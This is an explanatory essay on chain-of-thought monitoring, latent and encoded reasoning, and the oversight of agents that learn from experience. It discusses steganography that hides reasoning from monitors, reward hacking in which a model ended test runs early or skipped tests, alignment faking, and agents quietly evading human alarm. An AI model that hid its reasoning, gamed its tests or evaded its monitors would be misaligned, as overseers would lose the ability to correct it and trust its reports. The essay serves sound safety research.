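# Non-human reasoning in AI agents that learn from experience, and what it means for chain-of-thought monitoring

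## How language models reason in text, and how experiential agents differ

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This requires reasoning that the reader can follow. Some researchers expect the most capable future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions and much less from human writing, and such systems might not reason in words. How much of today's oversight would still work depends on what written reasoning does for current models and what would replace it.

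### Tokens, layers and the chain of thought

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text in *tokens*, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token is about three quarters of a word in English, so 10,000 tokens are roughly 7,500 words.

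Nearly all leading models use a design called the *transformer*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Within a layer, an *attention* step lets each position take in information from earlier positions, and a *feed-forward* step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If TF stands for one run (a *forward pass*), the first new token is x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ), the next is x₍ₙ₊₂₎ = TF(x₁, …, x₍ₙ₊₁₎), and so on. The numbers the network computes during a pass are its *activations*, and nobody can read them the way one reads a sentence.

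A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers or acts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write one by including a few worked examples in the prompt. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. When the same example also showed the working (5 tennis balls, plus 2 cans of 3, makes 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best known score at the time on a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

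In the models that Wei and colleagues tested, chain of thought helped because the models could use the intermediate steps to reach an answer, not just because writing them gave extra computing time. When the models printed a row of dots in place of the working, they scored about the same as with no working at all. Writing the working after the answer did not help either. The technique was meant to improve accuracy on problems such as arithmetic, and oversight was a side benefit. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

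### Why writing helps a transformer

A forward pass can do many computations in parallel, but only a fixed number in sequence, because the number of layers is fixed. Some problems are hard to split into parallel parts. In repeated squaring, for example, each step needs the result of the one before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task and similar ones, such as finding the combined effect of a long series of reshufflings. The networks needed only a few layers to succeed when they used a chain of thought, but without one they needed many more or failed altogether.

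Their theory fits the experiments. They model a network as a *Boolean circuit*, a diagram of simple logic gates wired together. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems that shallow circuits of a restricted type can solve (a class called AC⁰). If it can write T steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, provided that the lists of numbers inside the network grow slowly with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain growing only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a chain as long as the input adds real power on sequential problems. These theorems describe what some setting of the network's weights could compute and don't establish whether training would find that setting.

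Information inside a transformer moves forward along the text and up through the layers, but never back down. For example, when a model with 100 layers processes its 500th token, attention at layer 40 can use what layer 39 produced for tokens 1 to 499. It cannot use what layer 90 produced for token 499, even though that result already exists. Results from higher layers can reach lower ones only through the token the model outputs, which is fed back in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this point. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the network holds thousands of numbers at each position.

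Now suppose this 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers. Each token takes a pass through 100 layers, and each pass can build on the token before it, so the longest possible run of steps is 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000. But the model can take only 100 steps in a row between one token and the next, so anyone reading the chain of thought gets a glimpse of the computation every 100 steps.

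The figure of a million is an upper limit. Real chains of thought fall well short of it because many tokens are connecting words and many steps do not depend on the one before. Each token also gives only a small glimpse of the computation, because it shows only the point reached after 100 layers of parallel work.

A layer is itself an imprecise unit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a small rescaling operation should count as its own layer, and whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a simpler one. They break the network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count the operations on the longest path that does not pass through a readable point. They call this length the *opaque serial depth*. Adding n numbers, for instance, takes about log₂ n steps, because one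 can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. By this measure, the largest Gemma 3 model they examined, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, has a depth of at most 11,662.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers at each position, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 16,384, the formula gives 100 × (52 + 14 + 17) = 8,300. The 100 steps of the example become 8,300 finer ones, and the pattern stays the same. Writing more text lengthens the whole computation almost without limit, but it barely lengthens the part between two readable points, because the formula uses only the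 logarithm of S.

### Learning from reward, and learning from experience

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how things went. The training procedure then makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so an agent that plays chess can learn to give up a piece now for a win forty moves later. The trainer needs a way to score results but doesn't have to know the right move or show it to the agent, so the method can find strategies that no human has thought of.

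Language models now get a good deal of reinforcement learning. In 2022, people used prompts to get models to write out a chain of thought. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to make models produce long chains on their own. The reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so training shapes the chain of thought only through the answers it leads to. These models are still trained first to predict human text, so they start reinforcement learning with a human vocabulary.

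The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose going much further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the papers on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook in the field. They describe agents that learn mostly from their own interaction with the world and have four features.

An experiential agent would keep learning from a continuous *stream* of experience for months or years, whereas a chatbot usually carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. The agent could therefore accept a setback today for a gain much later. One of the paper's examples is a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices and adjusts its advice in response to long-term trends.

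An experiential agent's *actions and observations* are grounded in its environment, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with a person. The agent may click through the same screens as a human user, or run code and call other programs directly. Silver and Sutton also imagine a scientific agent that reads environmental sensors, points a telescope or moves a robotic arm in a laboratory.

An experiential agent's *rewards* are also grounded, meaning they measure what its actions did. Much current training relies on human judgement given in advance, such as an expert deciding whether a proposed cake recipe seems good. A grounded reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake, or from resting heart rate, exam results or the measured strength of a new material. People can therefore still supply the reward, as long as they report on consequences. Silver and Sutton sketch a second network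 that would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback would correct this network over time.

Finally, the agent *plans and reasons about experience*. It may have a *world model*, which it learns and uses to predict the effects of its actions. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and it would correct the model when its predictions were wrong. Silver and Sutton add that human language is probably not the best medium for thought. This claim is separate from the other three features, because an agent could have a long stream of experience, real-world actions and grounded rewards and still write all its plans in English.

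Agents can fit this definition to different degrees. Silver and Sutton point out that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of its experience is of people. Their own example of the transition to learning from experience, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by itself, so human work made up about 0.1% of the total.

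### Three ways in which reasoning stops being readable

An agent could keep producing text whose words no longer mean what a reader thinks they mean. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, calls this *encoded reasoning* and divides it into three forms. In *linguistic drift*, the model develops its own language, which the reader cannot follow even though the letters, and perhaps the words, are familiar. In *steganography*, the model writes text that reads normally but hides a message in details that look arbitrary, such as which of two synonyms it picks. *Alien reasoning* uses concepts that no human has. Schulz compares it to a proof in a highly abstract branch of mathematics, where a layperson may recognize the individual words but cannot follow the argument. An overseer would probably notice linguistic drift, even without understanding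 the text, but successful steganography would give no sign that anything was wrong.

The 100-layer model still produces a token every 100 steps, but a reader can no longer learn much from that token. Sheffield and colleagues' measure does not rise when a chain of thought turns to gibberish during ordinary training. They accept this limit because they want to be able to calculate the measure from a design before training begins.

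Reasoning can also move out of the text and into the activations. Researchers call this *latent reasoning*, and in public debate people often call it "neuralese". In one design, Meta's Coconut, the model feeds the numbers from its top layer straight back into the bottom layer instead of choosing a token. If the 100-layer model took 10,000 such steps, it could still do 1,000,000 layer computations in a row, but it would produce no readable text along the way. A milder design has *recurrent depth*, which means it runs some of the layers several times before each token. If 50 of the 100 layers ran ten times each, the model would do 550 layer computations in a row between tokens instead of 100, and it would still produce text to read.

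Memory can have a similar effect, which is directly relevant to agents that learn over a long stream. An agent that keeps notes in plain text leaves readable points in its computation. If it instead stores activations, reads them back later, works on them and stores the result, an item in its memory may depend on any amount of unseen computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers and the length of the text no longer limit such a system's opaque depth.

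Some agents never learned human language. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. It chooses a move by searching through possible continuations while a network estimates how promising each position is. One can record the whole search, but the record will contain only moves and numbers, with no reasons stated in words. Schulz mentions AlphaZero as the kind of system that gives chain-of-thought monitoring no written reasoning to read.

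An agent like AlphaZero never had a readable reasoning trace, which makes it different from a language model whose words drift or whose reasoning moves into activations. Discussions of "losing" readable reasoning tend to treat these cases as the same. With the language model, researchers can measure the decline against an earlier, readable model, and the developer can decide to go back. An agent like AlphaZero has no readable version to compare with or preserve, so a rule against making chains of thought worse would not apply to it.

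A single agent may well combine these cases. Silver and Sutton explicitly allow a planner to use a language model to propose each action or reason about its consequences. The health assistant might then write in clear English that it is comparing a gym with a podcast, while the prediction that settles the choice, a slightly lower resting heart rate by spring, comes from a world model that produces no text.

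## The case for reasoning beyond human language

Silver and Sutton consider it an advance when an agent bases its decisions on a world model instead of on reasoning written in English. They argue that human language is probably a poor medium for computation, that imitating human thought copies human mistakes, and that good plans rest on predicted consequences. Only the first argument is about language, since the other two would still hold for an agent that wrote down all its reasoning.

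### Language as a computer

The argument starts by granting that written reasoning lets a language model run any algorithm, in principle, before it answers, because the model can add tokens to its own context, read them back and carry on. Computer scientists call such a machine a *universal computer*. The classic example is the imaginary machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, which follows fixed rules and writes symbols on an endless paper tape. In a language model, the weights act as the rules and the context acts as the tape. Because a real context is limited, the model, like a laptop, is universal only until it runs out of memory.

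Any universal computer can imitate any other if it has enough steps and memory, but it may need many more steps. Turing's machine can multiply two ten-digit numbers, but it would have to move back and forth along its tape for a very long time to do what a pocket calculator does at once. So the fact that a model can work through anything in English is no evidence that English is a good way to do it. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium, and they suggest that better ones might use symbolic, distributed, continuous or differentiable computation.

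They don't explain these four words, but each has a standard meaning. *Symbolic* computation manipulates signs by strict rules, as algebra and program code do. A *distributed* representation spreads one idea over many numbers, each of which also helps represent other ideas. A network's activations already work this way. *Continuous* computation uses quantities that vary smoothly. A model that weights one route at 60% and another at 40% has to pick one when it writes a word, whereas a list of numbers can carry both forward in those proportions. In a *differentiable* computation, the training procedure can calculate how a tiny change at any step would alter the final result, and use that to improve all the steps together. Choosing a word interrupts that calculation, because no word is a tiny change away from another. The trainer then has to let the model try different words and see which ones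 lead to reward.

All this makes the claim plausible, especially since a single token carries at most about 17 bits. But Silver and Sutton don't estimate how much better another medium would be, which a developer would need to know. A model trained on human text already works well in human language and would have to learn any new medium from scratch, so a small gain might not justify the effort. Silver and Sutton say only that a self-learning system could "in principle" discover better ways of thinking, which leaves open whether training would find them.

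Reasoning in something other than human language would not always make oversight harder. A mathematician, for example, can often follow an argument more easily in symbols than in words. Oversight would be harder if an agent reasoned through distributed and continuous computation, because people could not read it.

### Human thought as a source of error

Silver and Sutton also worry that an agent trained to imitate human thoughts, or to match the answers of human experts, may adopt their false assumptions. They imagine training such an agent at different points in history. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and a thousand years ago by the will of God. Three hundred years ago it would have used Newton's mechanics, and fifty years ago quantum mechanics. People had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles to get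 from each of these to the next. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world in this way would become an "echo chamber" of what humans already know.

This is a persuasive case for experiments and grounded rewards, but a much weaker one against reasoning in language. Measurements persuaded physicists to give up Newtonian mechanics, but the physicists didn't need a new medium of thought to understand them. They wrote in German, English and mathematics before and after. An agent could likewise run experiments, learn from the results and describe each step in English. Silver and Sutton cite a system of this kind as one sign that the transition has begun. They quote the Chinese company DeepSeek on its R1 model, which developed problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning as text.

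A defender of Silver and Sutton's view could answer that new physics needed new concepts. The English of 1700 had no way to describe the quantum state of an electron, and students today need years to learn how. An agent with more experience than any human might form concepts that nobody has named, which is what Schulz means by alien reasoning. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go and changed how people play both games. Yet this example suggests that people can learn concepts that no human invented. Players picked up AlphaZero's strategies from its games without any explanation in words, and researchers have since found some of its chess concepts in its activations. But the players could study finished games for as long as they liked, and someone overseeing a working agent may need to understand an action before the agent takes it.

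Silver and Sutton argue that if a human expert has to approve each action in advance, the agent can never discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A monitor that blocked every plan it could not follow would limit the agent in the same way, but one that let such plans through would not really be checking them. Chain-of-thought monitoring partly avoids this dilemma because it looks for signs of misbehaviour, which does not require fully understanding the plan. For example, a reader who knows no chemistry can still recognize an intention to hide a result from the user.

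### Planning by predicted consequences

To plan, an agent gives its world model the present situation and a proposed action, and gets back a prediction of the next situation and the reward. The planner can then feed the predicted situation back in, try another action and look further ahead. If r̂₁ is the predicted reward after one step, r̂₂ the predicted reward after two, and so on, the planner looks for the series of actions with the highest total

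r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_T

over T steps. With ten possible actions a day there are 10⁵ = 100,000 plans for five days and 10³⁰ for thirty, so the planner has to search selectively. It carries out the first action of the best plan it has found and then plans again from the new situation.

The log of such a search might show that the gym scored 7.4 and the podcast 7.1. These scores determined the choice, but they do not show why the gym should do better. How much more an overseer can learn depends on what the world model predicts. The health assistant's model predicts things that people can observe, such as the user's sleep. But MuZero, a game-playing system that Silver helped build at Google DeepMind, was trained only so that its internal numbers would lead to accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and final outcomes. The numbers did not have to correspond to the position on the board, so a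 forecast several moves ahead might mean nothing to a human player.

Where the planner also calls on a language model, as Silver and Sutton allow, people could still read part of the agent's reasoning.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Their main example of a system that already reasons unlike a human is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program. It was the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean keeps a list of the statements that remain to be proved. AlphaProof's neural network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or replaces the current statement with what remains to be proved. The program searches through many sequences of steps until no statements are left, and it learns from the proofs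 that succeed.

In a proof that the square of any even number is even, for example, one step might write the number as 2k, and the next might rewrite (2k)² as 2 × 2k², which is twice a whole number. AlphaProof may try thousands of dead ends, including many that no mathematician would consider, before it finds such steps. These failed attempts don't affect the check, because Lean examines only the finished proof. Non-human reasoning can therefore produce results that anyone with a computer can verify.

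A more recent case shows how much checking an argument can differ from reading it, although it involves a mathematician working with a language model, not an experiential agent. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct within about a day.

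Nobody had read the argument in the ordinary sense. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge published no version for human readers because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He added that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and his own account of them "might make zero sense". Length was part of the difficulty. thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%.

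Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim at the top of the file, but, as Hindustan Times explains, it cannot confirm that this claim correctly states the famous problem. People have to check that themselves. This still saves an overseer a great deal of work, because they only have to understand the statement of the theorem and can leave Lean to check millions of lines of argument.

A proof only has to be correct, but most of the work that Silver and Sutton have in mind is harder to check. Nobody can write down in advance everything that a good health recommendation must satisfy, for example. Silver and Sutton also describe an agent that earns reward for lowering the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Sensors could confirm that the level had fallen, but they would give the same reading if the agent had lowered it by cutting off a country's electricity. Even with the Riemann proof,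 the reviewers did not rely on correctness alone. Mint reports that they ran their checks on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test his side of the argument. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) describes its first year. The company was founded in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round by a European company. The British government's investment arm also invested, and Sovereign AI (2026) describes the aim as systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Silver's own description,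 an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

The most detailed description of the plan comes from two investors, Huang and Lin, who have an interest in promoting it. They write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will have no pre-training and no human examples to imitate. They say it will learn everything, from basic movement to scientific discoveries, through the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They expect it to develop non-human strategies for reasoning.

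If this description is right, the company is going further than the 2025 paper. AlphaProof started with human proofs, and the planner in the paper could use a language model. A system that had never seen human text would, like AlphaZero, have no English reasoning to preserve. Huang and Lin include language among the inventions it might rediscover, but nothing in such training would make that language a human one. The system might later learn English to deal with people. Its English sentences would then be actions taken to get results, like moving a robotic arm. An overseer would have no particular reason to treat them as a record of how it thinks.

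Huang and Lin cite Go as evidence that human data can hold a system back. They write that when Silver's team removed human games from the training, the program's rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. This comparison overstates the effect of removing human games, because the later program, AlphaGo Zero, also had a better design. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero gives a rating of about 4,850 for AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but did learn from human games. Leaving those games out may therefore have added only about 300 points. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Silver and Sutton themselves write that earlier agents of this kind did not move from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world.

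Huang and Lin do not discuss how anyone would oversee the system. According to Kahn, the six senior people who joined Ineffable in 2026 cover reinforcement learning, science, research engineering, computing infrastructure, fundraising and operations, and "mission acceleration". None of them has a stated responsibility for safety or interpretability. This is weak evidence of the company's priorities, since the six are not the whole staff and Ineffable declined to comment beyond confirming the hires.

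Sutton has continued to make the general case, including in his first large public talk after receiving the Turing Award, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and Khurram Javed, he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because "all learning is continual". If an agent keeps learning after its release, a safety test from January may not describe the agent in June, so overseers would need to test it again. Readable reasoning would give them some idea of what had changed between tests.

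### Safety when nobody can read the reasons

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks, and that agents pursuing goals on their own for months leave people fewer chances to step in. They also describe three benefits: an experiential agent can notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour, people can correct its rewards by trial and error, and physical experiments take time. They do not ask whether these benefits would remain if overseers could not read the agent's reasoning.

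An agent that learns from experience could adjust when a machine breaks down or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system may carry on as before. Silver and Sutton suggest that such an agent could also recognize when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and then avoid that behaviour. No one has to read the agent's reasoning for it to do either, because the agent does the observing itself.

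But an agent can avoid complaints without fixing their cause. Suppose a user objects that the health assistant's exercise plan is exhausting. The assistant could make the plan easier, but it could also stop asking about tiredness, or ask only in the morning when the user feels fresh. If the reward depends on complaints, all three may score equally well, and a world model that predicts future conversations would help the assistant find the question least likely to prompt a complaint. Someone who sees only that the user is content can't tell whether the assistant fixed the plan or avoided the subject. A readable plan might show which it chose, so this benefit loses much of its value when the reasoning is hidden.

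Broken equipment raises a similar problem. Silver and Sutton count it as an advantage that an agent could learn to work around failed hardware. Someone would have to teach it to tell a failed part from a restriction people imposed on purpose, since both stop it from reaching its goal.

Correcting rewards by trial and error depends on user feedback, which changes how the agent's reward combines its measured signals. If the user's heart rate improves but the user is miserable, the feedback should shift weight to other signals. Silver and Sutton apply this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make them. In their version, people show concern and the reward changes before that happens. They compare this with how humans adjust the goals they set one another, and add that there is "no guarantee of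 perfect alignment".

This seems likely to work for ordinary mistakes, even without access to the agent's reasons. Silver and Sutton propose exam results as the reward for an agent that teaches Spanish. If the agent raised a student's marks by drilling the questions that always come up, a teacher could find out by setting an unfamiliar exam or talking to the student in Spanish. The harm would be small, and the agent's reward would be corrected.

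The paperclip example depends much more on timing. An agent that used 0.1% of the world's steel and doubled its consumption every month would reach 1% in the fourth month, 10% in the seventh and all of it by the end of the tenth. If people became alarmed at 10%, they would have a little over three months to change the reward, which might be enough. But the agent might instead spend most of the year signing contracts for mines and shipping, as any growing manufacturer would, and increase production only at the end. People would then see nothing alarming in its behaviour until very late, although they could have spotted the danger in the first month if they had been able to read its plan.

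The long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want makes the quiet version more likely, because an observer cannot judge a step on its own when it is meant to bring a benefit only months later. According to a Future of Life Institute discussion of AlphaGo, the meaning of some of its moves became clear only later in the game, because they did not serve the usual aims, such as taking territory. A Go player who understands such a move too late loses a game and can study the record afterwards.

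The comparison with human goal-setting also assumes that people can understand how the results were achieved. A manager who sees a salesperson's figures double can ask how it happened and will usually be able to follow the answer. If nobody could read an agent's reasons, the manager would have only the figures to go on until a customer complained. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the reward scheme itself, whether or not people can read the agent's reasoning.

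Silver and Sutton point out that even a drug designed with AI has to go through trials, which take time, and they suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Of the possible safeguards, this one depends least on readable reasoning, because the trials take just as long whether or not anyone understands why the agent proposed the drug.

This slowdown applies only to progress that needs physical experience. AlphaProof generated its hundred million proofs inside a computer, and AlphaZero played its games there. Much AI research also consists of writing code and training networks, so self-improvement could proceed without waiting for laboratory experiments. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that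 the company will automate some of its own research. If the world "built to teach" Ineffable's system is a simulation, most of the system's learning would avoid the slowdown too.

When an agent's work requires physical experiments on drugs or materials, a developer could run a thousand of them in parallel, but each would still take just as long. Overseers could use that time to look for problems. Without reasoning they could read, they would have to find those problems in the early results.

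## The case for keeping reasoning readable

People who oversee today's language models can sometimes spot a problem before they see any results, because the model writes out its plan. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is a rare opportunity for AI safety, and that developers could lose it through ordinary changes in how they build models. Their July 2025 paper has about forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, who wrote as individuals rather than for their employers.

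In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak (2025) says it is lucky that today's agents reason in readable text. Ten years earlier, he recalls, researchers expected agents to reason entirely in long lists of numbers. Overseers could have judged such agents only by their behaviour. Ineffable Intelligence's plan to train without human text could produce agents of this kind.

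### Why models write their reasons down

The case depends on how developers train reasoning models. When a user prompts a chatbot to think step by step, the reasoning is part of its output, so it may look good because developers train outputs to look helpful and harmless. By contrast, developers typically score only a reasoning model's final answer, so its chain of thought can contain things that training would discourage in the answer, including an intention to cheat.

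Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information there, *necessity* and *propensity*. Necessity follows from the transformer's fixed number of layers. To complete a plan that takes 5,000 steps in a row, the 100-layer model from earlier has to pass through the text about 50 times. They expect that many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as sabotaging a project without getting caught, need long planning of this kind. They add that people can usually understand the text, because the models started from human writing.

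The paper points out gaps in this argument. A model could do the harmless part of its reasoning in the text and the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous actions also need little thought. An agent with access to a company's bank account could do a lot of damage with a single payment, and people are giving agents more tasks with similar stakes. As models learn to do more reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write it out.

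Propensity means that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak reports that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of the chain of thought when instructed to. Propensity is a weaker basis for safety because it can change. A model might stop writing out its reasoning after learning that someone reads it, or because training rewards shorter answers.

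Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference would matter most with a model trying to hide something, since it would write out its reasoning only if it had to. Most tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness don't help settle this, because they use simple questions that a model can answer without any working. Korbak thinks these tests have led researchers to overstate the problem, and he cites work by Google DeepMind and the research organization METR suggesting that chains of thought become more faithful as tasks get harder. There is still substantial evidence that chains of thought leave out some of a model's reasoning.

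### What overseers use the text for

Developers already rely on chains of thought to monitor models in training and agents at work. During training, a monitor can catch reward hacking, and researchers can then fix the loophole before the model learns to depend on it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI uses monitoring this way and also monitors the agents it runs inside the company. When a monitor flags an agent's action, the developer can block it, replace it with a safer one or pass the case to a person.

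The reasoning text is especially useful when an action looks innocent. In one case Korbak and colleagues mention, a model explained that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Without that explanation, a log of its actions would show only a transfer, which might be what the user wanted.

Researchers also read chains of thought to check whether a test measured what they intended. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. A model may also fail because of a bug in the test software, or succeed because it has memorized the answer. Any of these can make a score misleading, and the reasoning often shows which one happened. The reasoning can also reveal a model's goals. In experiments where models pretended to share their developers' aims, their chains of thought often made the pretence explicit, which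 warns researchers even if the model has not yet done anything wrong.

Chains of thought can also support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Schulz proposes one based on two claims that a developer can test. The first is that the model cannot do anything very dangerous without writing a chain of thought, and the second is that a monitor would detect anything dangerous it did with one.

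### Catching cheats with and without the text

The best-known measurement comes from a March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. It studied the company's most advanced model at the time, which was still in training. The model earned reward when software it wrote or repaired passed a set of automatic tests. It found two ways to pass without doing the work. One ended the run before all the tests were done, and the other made the program skip them. Both soon spread to nearly every training task.

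Baker and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, to detect the cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the agent's actions and final output, and the other also saw the chain of thought. The table gives the share of cheating runs that each version caught.

| Type of cheating | Actions and output only | With the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the run early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
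| Both together | 60% | 95% |

Out of 1,000 cheating runs, the monitor that couldn't read the agent's reasoning would miss 400, and the monitor that could would miss 50. A slightly larger share of the better monitor's alarms appeared to be false, since about 77% matched one of the two known cheats, against 81% for the other monitor. But Baker and colleagues had told both monitors to look for any kind of cheating and then checked for only these two kinds, so an alarm about any other kind counted as a mistake.

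GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the agent it was monitoring, but it could still detect cheating. When the agent had written that it would get around the tests, GPT-4o did not have to work out what the code did. Even the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught some of the cheating. This matters for oversight because people will want to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task.

The two cheats in the table were easy to find without the monitor. Baker and colleagues could identify both afterwards with a simple text search, and researchers noticed one of them at the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor was probably more useful for rarer tricks that worked on only a few problems, such as copying the expected answers out of the test files. No figure like the 95% exists for these tricks, because nobody has a complete list of cases to compare the monitor's detections with.

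### A score for monitorability

One study of cheating in programming cannot show how well monitoring works in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 broader evaluations covering 24 environments. It treats monitorability as a joint property of the agent and the monitor, so the score falls when the agent is confusing and rises when the monitor is more capable.

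The evaluations come in three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the task and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent. For example, the researchers may add a hint that points to a particular answer.
- *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a piece of mathematics that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the one the agent used.
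- *Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently. The agent might face a programming task that it can only pass by cheating, and the monitor has to say whether it cheated.

None of these requires the chain of thought to be a complete record. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers and never writes that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not fully faithful because it leaves out part of the computation, but any reader who knows that fact can follow it. Monitoring can fail either because the chain of thought omits the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand it.

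OpenAI scores the results with a metric called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. If a monitor flags 80% of the cheating runs and doesn't flag 95% of the honest ones, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if only one run in a hundred involved cheating, a monitor that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time.

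A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the monitor that scored 0.76 watches 10,000 runs, 100 of which involve cheating. It catches 80 of those but also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest runs, or 495, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Korbak and colleagues point out that this may not matter if the developer can easily have the model try again after each alarm. It would matter if a person had to investigate every alarm.

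Scoring an intervention test requires estimating how much the change affected the agent. Suppose a model chooses the hinted answer in 18 of 30 attempts with the hint and in 6 of 30 without it. About 12 of the 18 are due to the hint, and the model would probably have given the other 6 anyway. The metric takes this proportion into account.

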